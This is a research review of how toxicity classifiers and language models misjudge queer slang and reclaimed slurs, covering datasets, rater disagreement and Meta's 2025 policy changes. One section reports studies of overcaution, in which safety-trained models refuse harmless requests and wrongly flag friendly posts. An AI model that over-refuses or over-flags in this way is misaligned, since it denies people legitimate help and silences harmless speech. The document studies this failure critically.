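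The tested models, which had between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, predicted the SLAyiNG sentences less well than standard English versions of the same sentences. They did worse on nonbinary and drag slang than on other queer slang, and also did worse on slang of African-American and Latine origin. These findings overlap, since much drag slang comes from the ballroom scene that Black and Latine queer people created. The gap for nonbinary slang was smaller in larger models. Current commercial models are far larger than any in this test, so their gap may be much smaller, but measuring it requires access to the probabilities they assign.

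A model's ability to predict slang is an imperfect measure of its ability to understand it. A rare word is hard to predict even for a model that can interpret it correctly. A model can also learn that "queen" often follows "yas" without learning to recognize when the phrase is sarcastic.

The researchers looked for a link between how well a model fits queer slang and how biased it is against queer people. They measured bias with WinoQueer, a test made of sentence pairs in which one sentence applies a stereotype to queer people and the other applies it to someone else. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about queer people, so 50% means no overall preference. The correlation between bias and fit was −0.34 (p = 0.09). If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up about one time in eleven, so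 the result isn't statistically significant. Even if the true correlation were this strong, it would account for only about 12% of the variation (0.34 squared).

Veloso and colleagues then tried to improve the fit by training OLMo-1B, a small open model, on 80% of the SLAyiNG sentences, or about 2,700. On the remaining 20%, bits per byte fell from 1.61 to 1.34, which makes a 60-character sentence about 70,000 times more probable to the model. Part of the gain may come from the model adapting to short Reddit comments and podcast excerpts rather than learning the slang. Because the split was random, many terms probably appeared in both parts, so the test doesn't show how well the model would handle new slang.

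After this training, the model's overall WinoQueer score was 51%, almost exactly the ideal. This average is misleading, because the score was 23% for gay people, 47% for transgender people and 88% for nonbinary people. The team tried five learning rates (settings for how strongly each example changes the model), and the nonbinary score stayed above 85% with each. Training on friendly queer slang evidently didn't stop the model from favouring stereotypes about nonbinary people.

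### Judging harm

After filtering, human annotators labelled the SLAyiNG sentences for sense, harm and whether the author seemed to be in-group. The public dataset contains 3,405 sentences that use a term in a queer sense and were considered harmless by the annotators. Another 121 sentences, which seemed to be in-group speech but might be harmful, are available only on request.

One toxicity classifier flagged 7.81% of the harmless sentences as toxic (266 sentences), and another flagged 31.16% (1,061 sentences). A platform's choice of classifier could therefore quadruple the number of wrongly flagged posts. These figures don't measure missed hostility, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score perfectly.

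Classifiers make both kinds of error on a smaller set of 790 sentences covering 316 slang terms. Half the sentences are harmful and half are harmless. Veloso and colleagues tested four classifiers on the set: the hate-speech filter used to build the Dolma training corpus, Detoxify, and two models trained on ToxiGen. The last column of the table gives the false positive rate, calculated from the published precision and recall.

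| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless sentences flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma's hate-speech filter | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 6% |
| Detoxify | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 13% |
| ToxiGen RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 12% |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 31% |

The paper calls HateBERT the best of the four classifiers because of its F1. HateBERT caught more of the harmful sentences than the others did, but it also flagged 121 of the 395 harmless ones, more than twice as many as any other classifier. If only 2% of posts were harmful and its detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, about 19 in 20 of its flags would be wrong. The other three classifiers had a lower F1 than the 0.67 that flagging every sentence would score on this set.

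Veloso and colleagues compare Detoxify's F1 of 0.65 with its F1 of 0.25 on in-group posts in QueerReclaimLex, and conclude that reclaimed slurs are especially likely to mislead classifiers. This is plausible, but most of the difference comes from the mix of posts. With an even mix, Detoxify's F1 on QueerReclaimLex would be about 0.6.

False positive rates are a better way to compare the two datasets. Detoxify flagged about half of the harmless in-group posts in QueerReclaimLex and 13% of the harmless sentences in SLAyiNG. Part of this gap is probably due to slurs, which most SLAyiNG sentences don't contain. The rest is because QueerReclaimLex over-represents posts that Detoxify scores highly.

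None of these four classifiers is an LLM that can follow a written policy. The best evidence on how LLMs judge harm still comes from reclaimed slurs, and it doesn't show how often they would flag a harmless post about "eggs" or "anticistamines".

### How chatbots reply to queer slang

An LLM could also treat slang differently in conversation, outside moderation. *Guardrails, not Guidance* (Tint, 2025) measured the emotional tone of replies from seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. All seven gave more negative and less positive replies to prompts that were more similar to queer slang.

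Tint used 500 pairs of questions from the website Quora and measured how close each question was to a list of 57 queer slang terms. Software turned every term and every question into a vector. The measure was Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely the terms spread in each direction:

*F* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here *x* is the question's vector, *μ* is the average vector of the slang terms, and *S* describes their spread. A lower *F* means the question is more like the slang. A classifier then scored each reply for 28 emotions, and Tint compared differences in these scores with differences in *F*. Replies to the more slang-like questions scored higher for disapproval and lower for approval in every model.

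The agreement between models is less convincing than it looks because they all answered the same questions. If the questions closer to the slang list also tended to be about unhappier subjects, all seven models would give more negative replies to them. Tint chose the pairs at random without checking for queer slang, and most Quora questions presumably don't contain any. The list of terms includes "toxic", so a question about a toxic relationship could count as close to queer slang and would also get a more negative reply than most questions.

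*S* has no inverse unless the researcher adjusts it, because the vectors have 384 dimensions and 57 terms are too few to describe the spread in all of them. The paper doesn't explain how Tint dealt with this.

A negative tone isn't necessarily hostile, either. The negative total includes sadness and remorse, so a sympathetic "I'm sorry that happened to you" could raise it. Tint acknowledges that the study didn't compare queer slang with other slang, so it can't show whether the models reacted to queerness or to informal language. A better test would ask each question in queer slang, in standard English, and in another group's slang.

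In a separate experiment, Tint compared 1,398 pairs of equivalent questions that differed in how strongly they assumed that people are straight and fit traditional gender roles. Models gave neutral replies more often to the versions with stronger assumptions, and some replies began with a disclaimer or a correction. Tint argues that developers have trained models to respond carefully to open prejudice without teaching them to treat queer language fairly. The claim about open prejudice has better support than the claim about queer language.

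A chatbot can write in queer slang without understanding it. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) created the queer-slang replies for its experiment by replacing stock phrases in ways a simple program could, changing "Great choice" to "Fierce choice" and "Hi friend" to "Hi henny".

### What a definition adds to moderation

A definition can prevent some errors. A model that takes "egg" literally would miss the accusation in the post about the school, which depends on the slang sense. But a model that learned only that "egg" relates to trans people might start flagging the fond memory of the drama club too.

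A definition can also be correct but omit information a moderator needs. Denitto and Savoldi found that some answers gave a term's core meaning but didn't mention that people had reclaimed it, or that it could be hurtful coming from an outsider. Such an omission could determine whether a moderator leaves a post up.

Definitions in the prompt can also make a model's explanations less specific to the post. In the audit by Chance and Chang, models without definitions explained friendly uses of the "b-word" with terms like "affectionately" and "playful". When given definitions, they relied on the same few words in their explanations for all three slurs, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride".

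High scores for defining queer slang are therefore weak evidence that a model can moderate it. Researchers could use SLAyiNG's 790 labelled sentences to test a current LLM on all three abilities with the same text. A better glossary would be worth trying if most of the wrong harm judgements came with wrong definitions or senses, but it would help little if the model usually understood the term and still misjudged the sentence.

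## What causes the errors?

Researchers have proposed at least five causes: the model doesn't know who is speaking, it has learned to treat certain words as signs of harm, its training text contained too little queer writing, its input leaves out the post's setting, and safety training has made it overcautious. Several of these could contribute to the same mistake, but they lead to different predictions, so experiments can partly separate them.

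### The missing speaker

Suppose a moderator sees a post with a reclaimed slur and knows nothing about its author. The annotators of QueerReclaimLex judged 15.5% of posts harmful with an in-group author and 82.4% with an out-group author. If *q* is the share of in-group people among the authors of such posts, then

P(harmful) = 0.155*q* + 0.824(1 − *q*) = 0.824 − 0.669*q*

This passes 0.5 when *q* is about 0.48. The best guess is "harmful" below that value and "harmless" above it. The values of *q* in the table are invented.

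| Setting | *q* | Chance of harm | Best guess | Wrong guesses, author unknown | Wrong guesses, author known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans forum | 0.90 | 22% | Harmless | 22% | 16% |
| Mixed community | 0.50 | 49% | Harmless | 49% | 17% |
| General feed | 0.20 | 69% | Harmful | 31% | 17% |

The same words therefore call for opposite decisions on the trans forum and the general feed. A classifier that uses only the text and applies one threshold to both places must get one wrong. Knowing who the author is helps most in the mixed community, where guessing from the words alone is little better than chance.

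The calculation depends on several assumptions. First, *q* describes the people who write such posts, not everyone on the platform. Even if only 2% of users are in-group, *q* reaches 0.48 when each of them writes such posts about 46 times as often as other users do. That is quite possible for a sentence like "Not all of us can code", so *q* may not be low for every phrase in a general feed.

Second, the calculation assumes that the two harm rates hold on the platform. They may not, because the templates came from gender-queer people's own tweets and the definition of harm was stricter for outsiders.

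Third, a cut-off of 0.5 treats a missed attack and a wrongful removal as equally bad. A platform that considers a missed attack three times as bad should flag any post with a chance of harm above 0.25. It would then flag these posts wherever *q* is below 0.86, including on a forum where four in five authors are in-group.

Finally, the calculation ignores everything in the post except the presence of a slur, although the rest of the wording often helps show whether the post is harmful. For instance, Dorn and colleagues report that annotators never judged a post harmful when an in-group author was recalling a time someone had used the slur.

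People can't reliably work out the missing speaker from a single sentence either. When Veloso and colleagues compared volunteers' labels for queer slang with those of their main annotator, agreement was 0.79 on the meaning of the term and 0.66 on harm, but only 0.22 on whether the author was in-group. (The measure, Gwet's AC1, corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.)

Missing information about the speaker can't be the only cause of the errors. Dorn and colleagues' identity prompt told the models who the speaker was. On posts that clearly came from in-group authors, it reduced wrongful flags for GPT-3.5 and Mistral but not for LLaMA 2, and all three models still wrongly flagged some of these posts. The annotators had the same information about the author and judged the posts harmless.

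### Words as cues for harm

A classifier can learn to treat a word as harmful because it often appears in toxic comments. Suppose developers train one on 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. The word "trans" appears in 50 comments, and 30 of those are toxic, because many of the comments came from arguments about trans people. Comments with the word are then toxic 60% of the time, compared with 10% for comments in general. The model can reduce its training errors by counting the word itself as evidence of toxicity, which makes it more likely to flag a harmless post that contains the word, such as one about tomato plants.

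Slurs should have a stronger effect, especially if the annotators marked friendly uses as toxic. Relying on words it has learned to associate with toxicity would also make a model miss hostile posts that contain none of them.

Researchers test for such associations by changing the identity word in a fixed sentence and checking whether the verdict changes. An early example is *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon and colleagues, 2018). HateCheck (Röttger and colleagues, 2021) made the method systematic with shared templates and found classifiers both flagging harmless text and missing hateful text. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, the classifiers of the time misjudged abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups.

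Older detectors can still flag harmless text because it contains identity words. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people as hateful, of which 508 (about 85%) were harmless. One harmless text began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." All but one of the detectors had trouble with this group. However, the earlier study that this one repeats found nothing similar, so a difference in the data or labels may be partly responsible.

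Current LLMs seem to have mostly stopped flagging harmless sentences for containing identity words, but they still flag some for containing slurs. In the September 2026 test reported in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This gap overstates any bias against the word "Black", because 8 of the 13 false alarms were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Comparing identical sentences reduced the excess to 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. False alarms about gay people also came mainly from reclaimed slurs and from innocent words that look like slurs.

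Across the four models, differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared when the sentences were the same. This is encouraging for the tomato post, but the test had only 96 harmless templates per group, so one extra mistake changes a rate by about one percentage point. The sentences are also short and artificial, and all four models come from Chinese developers.

Slurs and swear words explain only some false alarms. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven LLMs on comments that people had labelled harmless. All eleven flagged comments containing an offensive term more often than those without one. But roughly half of GPT-4o's false alarms across three datasets contained no offensive term.

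These two findings are consistent because comments without offensive terms were much more common (about 65,700, compared with 12,100 that had them). If the false alarms were split evenly between the two groups, a comment with an offensive term was more than five times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

Wang and colleagues suspected that some of the other false alarms came from associations with whole topics. They began each of 5,000 harmless comments with a short introduction that placed the comment in a discussion about politics, the workplace, Democrats, Republicans or no particular topic. Compared with the neutral introduction, the politics introduction raised the false positive rate by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 for GPT-3.5. The largest increase for any topic was 1.2 points, for GPT-3.5 with the Republicans introduction.

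The experiment shows that changing the topic can change the verdict on the same comment, but the effect was tiny. It didn't include trans people as a topic. A model might treat posts about them as political and be slightly more likely to flag them, but that is a guess.

For reclaimed slurs, the best evidence of word association is still the regression on QueerReclaimLex, in which the choice of slur explained far more of the variation in the LLMs' scores than in the annotators' labels. Neither that result nor the HateCheck swaps can show where the association came from. Researchers would have to change the training data and retrain the model to find out.

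### What filters remove from training text

LLMs learn most of their language from huge collections of web pages, which developers filter before training. If a filter removes ordinary queer writing, the training data contains fewer friendly uses of slurs and less queer slang. The model may then rely on the hostile uses that remain. If this explanation is right, models trained on less queer text should make more mistakes on queer posts.

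Good evidence supports the first step, at least for one older collection. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examines C4, a collection of web pages that Google researchers used to train the language model T5. C4's makers discarded every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list, originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean, includes "sex" as well as slurs, so a page that uses the phrase "sex assigned at birth" contains a banned word.

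Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 discarded pages into 50 clusters by subject. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, religion and infant care. The researchers then measured how strongly various identity words went with removal, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(word and removed) / (P(word) × P(removed))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is above 0 if the filter removes pages containing a word more often than it removes pages in general. Words about sexual orientation had the highest values. In a sample of 50 removed pages, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

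"Heterosexual" was also among the words with the highest values, so the list may have penalised any discussion of sexuality rather than queer people in particular. The researchers also counted "transgender" and "non-binary" but don't single these out as especially affected.

The list also removed 42% of pages that a language model classed as African-American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. This could matter for drag slang, much of which comes from Black and Latine communities.

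It is hard to know whether developers still use such lists. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most recent ones don't disclose enough for anyone to reproduce the filters. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 didn't mention filtering for harm.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also applied seven filters to web pages from 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Perspective removed less than 0.2% for every group. Two quality filters, which keep pages that resemble sources such as Wikipedia, removed between 11% and 45%, with a smaller share of mentions removed for women than for men. The study didn't count trans or nonbinary people separately.

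Quality filters could matter more for queer slang than toxicity filters do, because they remove so much text. This is a guess, but it fits Veloso and colleagues' finding that small models predicted queer slang better when the training mix contained ordinary Common Crawl pages than when it contained FineWeb, a more heavily filtered selection from the same web archive. The toxicity filter used for the Dolma training collection flagged only about 8% of SLAyiNG's harmless sentences, so a filter like that would leave most such sentences in place. But a quality filter that favors text resembling Wikipedia could still remove a chatty forum post with no slur in it.

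Only one experiment has directly tested the second step, from filtered text to moderation errors. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of the same collections. They then trained each model further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, and tested how well it could tell the two apart.

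Models became worse at identifying toxicity as the researchers removed more toxic text from the original training data. They did best when the researchers instead removed the text that was least toxic. This supports the idea that a model that has seen little hostility will miss more of it.

Quality filtering had the opposite effect, improving toxicity detection by about 2%, and performance was still rising when the filter had removed 55% of the text. This doesn't rule out harm to queer posts, because Longpre and colleagues didn't test queer slang or reclaimed slurs. A filter could help a model recognise open abuse while removing the friendly examples it needs to interpret in-group posts correctly.

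The age of the training text also matters. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Performance fell as the gap between the training text and the test material grew, and fell faster when the test material was newer. Further training on examples from the test material's year didn't remove the effect. None of the tasks involved hate speech, but new slang and dog whistles should cause the same difficulty.

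### Tone, pictures and threads

A system that receives only the text of a post misses anything the author expressed through images or sound. "I hate you, you look incredible" can be a compliment between drag performers, and a laugh in a video would confirm it. If the pest-control post were a photograph of the flag with the caption "Somebody call pest control", the caption alone would read like a complaint about real pests.

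Wang and colleagues mention that GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are," which nobody could judge without the message before it. It is kind as a reply to "I'm not pretty enough for this dress" but cruel as a reply to "I'm not a freak." Judging a comment also depends on the community's norms. Members of a drag forum may expect to trade insults, while a newcomer to a support group would not.

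If lost context causes errors, restoring it should reduce both wrongful flags and missed attacks. The evidence described so far is only suggestive. In the Polish case, the author's biography and the picture made the hostility much clearer. Lu and Jurgens identified blocklisted users far better from their recent tweets and the accounts they followed than from single tweets. But these comparisons changed the task or the amount of data as well as the context. None of the studies covered here tested a model on the same posts about trans people with and without the image, the thread or the forum's rules.

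Context also helps only if the model uses it. HateCheck contains 173 sentences that quote hate speech to object to it, so each sentence includes the context needed to judge it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of them. In its explanations, the model identified the offensive words as a quotation but still condemned the sentence. Even with the whole thread as input, a model could likewise flag a gender-queer person who repeats an insult to complain about it.

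### Does safety training make models over-flag?

After the initial training, developers usually train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and avoid offensive replies. If this safety training penalises harmful answers more heavily than unnecessary refusals, the model may become more likely to flag any text that looks sensitive. Wang and colleagues name safety training as a plausible reason for over-flagging, alongside the mix of topics in the initial training text, but they didn't test the effect of safety training.

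The hypothesis predicts that a model will flag more harmless posts after safety training than before it. The available experiments measure refusals instead.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a technique in which a safety-trained model guides another model's answers as they are being written. With Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and from 11.0% to 22.3% on another set. Some of this increase may come from the technique itself, since refusals of harmful requests, at least, also rose a great deal when the guiding model had no safety training.

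Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine LLMs to rewrite hateful text without the hate. The models often refused this harmless task, particularly when the text was more toxic or concerned nationality, religion or political ideology. Translation greatly reduced refusals when the models rewrote the English text in Chinese and the result was translated back. This suggests the models were reacting partly to the English wording, since the meaning stayed much the same.

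Neither study shows that safety training causes moderation errors, because a chatbot that refuses to rewrite a hateful post may still label a friendly one correctly. The subjects that Im and colleagues single out also do not include gender identity.

The QueerReclaimLex results are weak evidence for the hypothesis. Among posts clearly by in-group authors, Mistral 7B with the plain prompt wrongly flagged far fewer than LLaMA 2 or GPT-3.5 did. Dorn and colleagues link to the original Mistral release, a base model without safety training, and describe their LLaMA 2 as trained with human feedback. But the three models also differ in size, data and developer, and any of these could explain why Mistral wrongly flagged fewer posts.

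Other results count against safety training as the main cause. Detoxify had no safety training, yet it wrongly flagged about as many posts as LLaMA 2 when both were tested on the same set. Wang and colleagues compared eleven LLMs and found lower false positive rates in commercial models than in open ones, and in larger models than in smaller ones from the same group. Commercial developers presumably do at least as much safety training as others, though their models may also be better for unrelated reasons.

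General caution can't explain why models miss hostility, because a stricter model would flag more of everything. In the HateCheck test, all four LLMs flagged personal insults such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck doesn't count as hate speech. Yet two of them missed hateful sentences about women but flagged the same sentences about other groups.

The evidence for this hypothesis is therefore thin. Some developers publish versions of an open model from before and after safety training, so researchers could run both on QueerReclaimLex and compare their false positive rates. They would need to check that the earlier version can follow the instructions.

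### Which causes have researchers tested?

The table separates what researchers changed in an experiment from what they have only inferred.

| Proposed cause | What researchers changed | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Missing speaker | The author's stated identity, for three older LLMs | How much this helps newer models on ordinary posts |
| Word association | The slur or identity word in a fixed sentence | That the association comes from the training data |
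| Filtered training text | Toxicity and quality filters, for small models | That losing queer text causes errors on queer posts |
| Lost context | The topic of the discussion, with very small effects | The effect of tone, images, threads and community norms |
| Safety training | A safety-trained model's influence on refusals | Any effect on moderation labels |

Undefined labels probably account for many of the missed supportive TikTok videos, but this is also an inference, because Leitner and colleagues never tested their definitions without the retrieved examples. Of the experiments in the table, only those on the speaker and on word association measured errors on reclaimed slurs. They show that both causes matter, but not how many errors each produces.

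## Who decides which posts are hostile?

A model counts as wrong about a post only when it disagrees with a label that somebody chose. Six transgender and nonbinary people labelled QueerReclaimLex, one annotator labelled all the TikTok videos, and crowd workers labelled the comments used to build many toxicity classifiers. Other people, or the same people with a different rulebook, might have labelled some of these posts differently, which would change a model's error rate even if the model stayed the same.

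### LGBTQ raters and everyone else

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, measured how much raters' identities affect their ratings. They recruited three groups of American raters: LGBTQ people, African Americans, and a control group of people who were neither. All three groups rated the same 25,500 comments from news sites. The researchers had selected two thirds of these comments because they mentioned LGBTQ people or African Americans. Five people from each group rated each comment for toxicity on a four-point scale, and also for identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats.

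On average, the LGBTQ and control groups barely differed. The odds that a control rater called a comment toxic were 0.957 times the odds for an LGBTQ rater, and 0.905 times for identity attacks. If control raters saw identity attacks in 10% of comments, LGBTQ raters would see them in about 10.9%. The difference is statistically significant mainly because the study collected 382,500 sets of ratings.

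The two groups disagreed more about particular comments than they did on average. For 12.5% of comments, their mean toxicity ratings were at least one point apart, with each group giving the higher rating about equally often. Much of this could be chance, because each mean came from only five people. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the means of two groups of five from the same pool will differ by a point or more about one time in nine. Comments with large gaps mentioned identity more often than comments with no gap (71% against 49%), but people probably disagree more about comments that mention identity, whatever their own identity.

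Some of the examples are still hard to attribute to chance. One commenter called homosexuality and "transgender sex" deviations from normal human behaviour. All the LGBTQ raters found this toxic, but none of the control raters did. Another commenter wrote sarcastically that Jesus told people to love their neighbour unless the neighbour is gay. Four of the five control raters called this toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. In these two cases the control raters made the same mistakes as the models: they missed hostility in calm language and flagged support that sounded hostile. Goyal and colleagues chose the examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps between the two groups' ratings, so these examples are not typical.

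The researchers also trained a small language model on each group's ratings. On HateCheck, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had an AUC of 0.79, and the control model had 0.75. On ordinary news comments, the control model did better, with 0.90 against 0.87. But a general crowd had labelled those comments, so a model that had learned LGBTQ raters' judgements lost points wherever those judgements differed from the crowd's. Goyal and colleagues point out that which model scores best therefore depends on who labels the test set.

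A much larger survey found a difference in the same direction. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ respondents were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic, as were young adults and people who had experienced harassment.

### Republicans, Democrats and independents

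Annotators' politics may matter at least as much as their identity. *Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,750 YouTube comments on LGBTQ news videos from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. One Republican, one Democrat and one independent labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ people, or as irrelevant. All three gave different labels to 11.3% of the comments.

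Among the 375 raters, Democrats and independents agreed most on the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48). Republicans agreed less with both groups (0.41 with Democrats and 0.40 with independents). Agreement between the 98 raters who said they were LGBTQ+ and the other raters was 0.45. Pofcher and colleagues conclude that political leaning affected the labels more than sexual orientation did.

That may be right, but the differences are small and the study's design can't fully show what caused them. Because each comment had only one rater from each political group, nobody can check how often two Republicans agreed with each other. If Republican raters were simply less consistent, they would have agreed less with everyone, even without sharing a different standard. Some disagreements may also come from ambiguous wording. One comment thanked someone for a story about "how messed up the treatment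 is for Trans people". The Republican rater called it negative, perhaps taking "treatment" to mean medical treatment, while the other two called it positive.

Pofcher and colleagues then compared the raters' labels with those of three LLMs in a zero-shot test. Accuracy in the table is the share of comments that the model and the rater labeled the same way.

| Model and measure | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
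|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, accuracy | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini, F1 for positive comments | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, F1 for negative comments | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, accuracy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, F1 for positive comments | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B, F1 for negative comments | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B, accuracy | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
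| Mistral 7B, F1 for positive comments | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B, F1 for negative comments | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

All three models matched Republicans least. The paper's abstract describes this as LLMs aligning more with liberal raters, which is true but easy to overstate. GPT-4o mini agreed with Democrats on about 166 more comments than with Republicans, but it disagreed with Democrats on about 1,500. In every model, the gap between the parties was also wider for positive comments than for negative ones, so these LLMs differed from Republicans more over what counts as support than over what counts as hostility.

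The models had to identify each comment's "stance towards the LGBTQ+ community" without seeing the study's annotation guidelines. Those guidelines settle some disputed cases in advance. For example, they count "Marriage should only be between a man and a woman" as a call for harmful policy, a label many religious conservatives would reject. The models are also small or old, and the comments concern LGBTQ people in general, so the figures may not hold for current systems or for posts about trans people.

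Differences between raters can carry over into a model trained on their labels. Pofcher and colleagues trained separate models on labels from Democratic, Republican and independent raters, then ran all three on 150,000 new comments. The Democratic and independent models agreed more with each other (kappa of 0.67) than with the Republican model (0.57). When a commenter wrote that there was nothing shameful about having "a transphobia", the Republican model labelled the comment positive and the other two labelled it negative.

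### Meta changes its rules

Platforms expect moderators to apply a policy regardless of their own opinion of a post, but policies change. On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". The table shows the main changes for posts about trans people, as described in the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025). The last row comes from Meta's separate bullying policy, which did not change.

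| What a post does | Before 7 January 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Denies that a protected group exists | Ban, in the most serious tier | No such rule |
| Calls for excluding trans people from sports | Unpublished guidance told reviewers to allow it | Public exception |
| Calls for excluding trans people from bathrooms | Only Meta's internal teams could allow it | Public exception that all reviewers apply |
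| Alleges mental illness or abnormality because of gender or sexual orientation | No exception to the ban on insults | Public exception |
| Misgenders a private adult | Ban, if that person reports the post | The same |

Gender identity is still a protected characteristic, and Meta still bans calls to exclude trans people from other parts of life. The exception for allegations of mental illness applies only when they are based on gender or sexual orientation, and not, for example, on religion.

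Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) quotes him calling gender identity a subject of "frequent political discourse and debate". Schneider's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (2025) reports that Meta also dropped its statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion". The Oversight Board had relied on similar reasoning when it condemned the Polish post about curtains.

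The rules on slurs may also have changed. Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025), in *TIDEs*, report that Meta's new guidelines let users post anti-trans slurs and call trans people "it". If those slurs include "tranny", the friendly dinner invitation would not break the rules even if an outsider had written it.

### A divided Board

On 23 April 2025, the Oversight Board ruled on two video posts. One showed a trans woman in a women's bathroom, with a caption calling her a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The other showed a trans girl winning a race, with a caption calling her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". The Board unanimously found that neither post broke the new Hateful Conduct policy, but its members disagreed about whether the posts broke the old one.

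The majority thought that, under the old policy, only a more categorical claim, such as "no one is transgender", would have counted as denying that trans people exist. They also found no call for exclusion, because nobody in either post demanded that the woman leave the bathroom or that the girl be disqualified. The minority thought that the captions presented all trans identities as a delusion, and that the posts as a whole clearly called for excluding trans women and girls.

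Meta told the Board that removing "indirect, implicit, or ambiguous attacks" would interfere with people's ability to discuss ideas. This matters for any test of coded hostility because a platform may leave an implicit attack up on purpose.

Under the bullying policy, the outcome depended on facts that the posts did not contain. Meta said the bathroom caption would have broken the rule against misgendering if the woman in the video had reported it herself. Other people reported it, so it stayed up. The caption about the runner, a minor, would have broken the same rule if Meta had not classed her as a "voluntary public figure", partly because she had once spoken to a school newspaper. The whole Board agreed that the interview was not a sufficient reason, but the majority accepted the classification because she had chosen to compete at state level. The minority replied that entering a race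 is not the same as seeking fame.

Members also disagreed about harm. The majority found no likely or imminent risk of violence or discrimination, and argued that suppressing such views drives people to platforms where they meet only like-minded users. The minority pointed to worsening violence against trans people and to threats and harassment linked to the account's creator, and concluded that only removal would adequately prevent harm. Some members of the majority added that Meta could choose stricter rules on misgendering but had no duty to do so.

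The Board recommended that Meta study how the January changes affect LGBTQ people, remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy, let a chosen contact report bullying on a target's behalf, and keep a target's own report from getting lost among duplicates. In June 2025, Meta updated its *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024) to say that it was assessing the feasibility of all four. According to the *2026 Social Media Safety Index* (2026), by the American LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD, the exception for allegations of mental illness was still in force in 2026. Meta's March 2026 report still listed the removal of "transgenderism" as under assessment.

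### Whose judgement should count?

Many researchers and advocates want the people a post targets to define harm, because they suffer most from it and have the most practice at recognising it. Goyal and colleagues argue that someone already makes this decision, because most datasets depend on a general crowd that may not understand in-group language. Lameiro and colleagues therefore hired four trans and nonbinary annotators, who met to settle their disagreements. GLAAD rejected the Board's description of the two videos as part of a public debate, replying that "LGBTQ people's humanity is not a matter of 'public debate.'"

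The sarcastic comment about Jesus is a good example of what targeted people can add. But they don't all agree, as the disagreements among the QueerReclaimLex annotators show. And even if a group judges that a claim hurts its members, that doesn't settle whether other people may make it, especially when the claim is about what the law should be.

People with gender-critical views stress that last point. In *Meta pledges to stop censoring gender-critical speech*, the British campaign group Sex Matters argues that women can't defend single-sex spaces and sports unless they can say plainly who is male. It compares its members to atheists, who don't believe in gods but don't deny that religious people exist, and holds that "trans women are men" likewise expresses disbelief in gender identity without denying that trans people exist. One public comment on the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate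 Videos* (2024) takes the same position: "It is not hate to identify males as males or men."

Sex Matters also cites the case of Maya Forstater, one of its founders, against the Center for Global Development, a think tank. In 2021, a British appeal tribunal ruled that gender-critical beliefs are "worthy of respect in a democratic society", so the Equality Act protects people from discrimination for holding them. The ruling concerns discrimination law and doesn't oblige a platform to publish anything. The tribunal also said that people with these beliefs can't misgender trans people with impunity.

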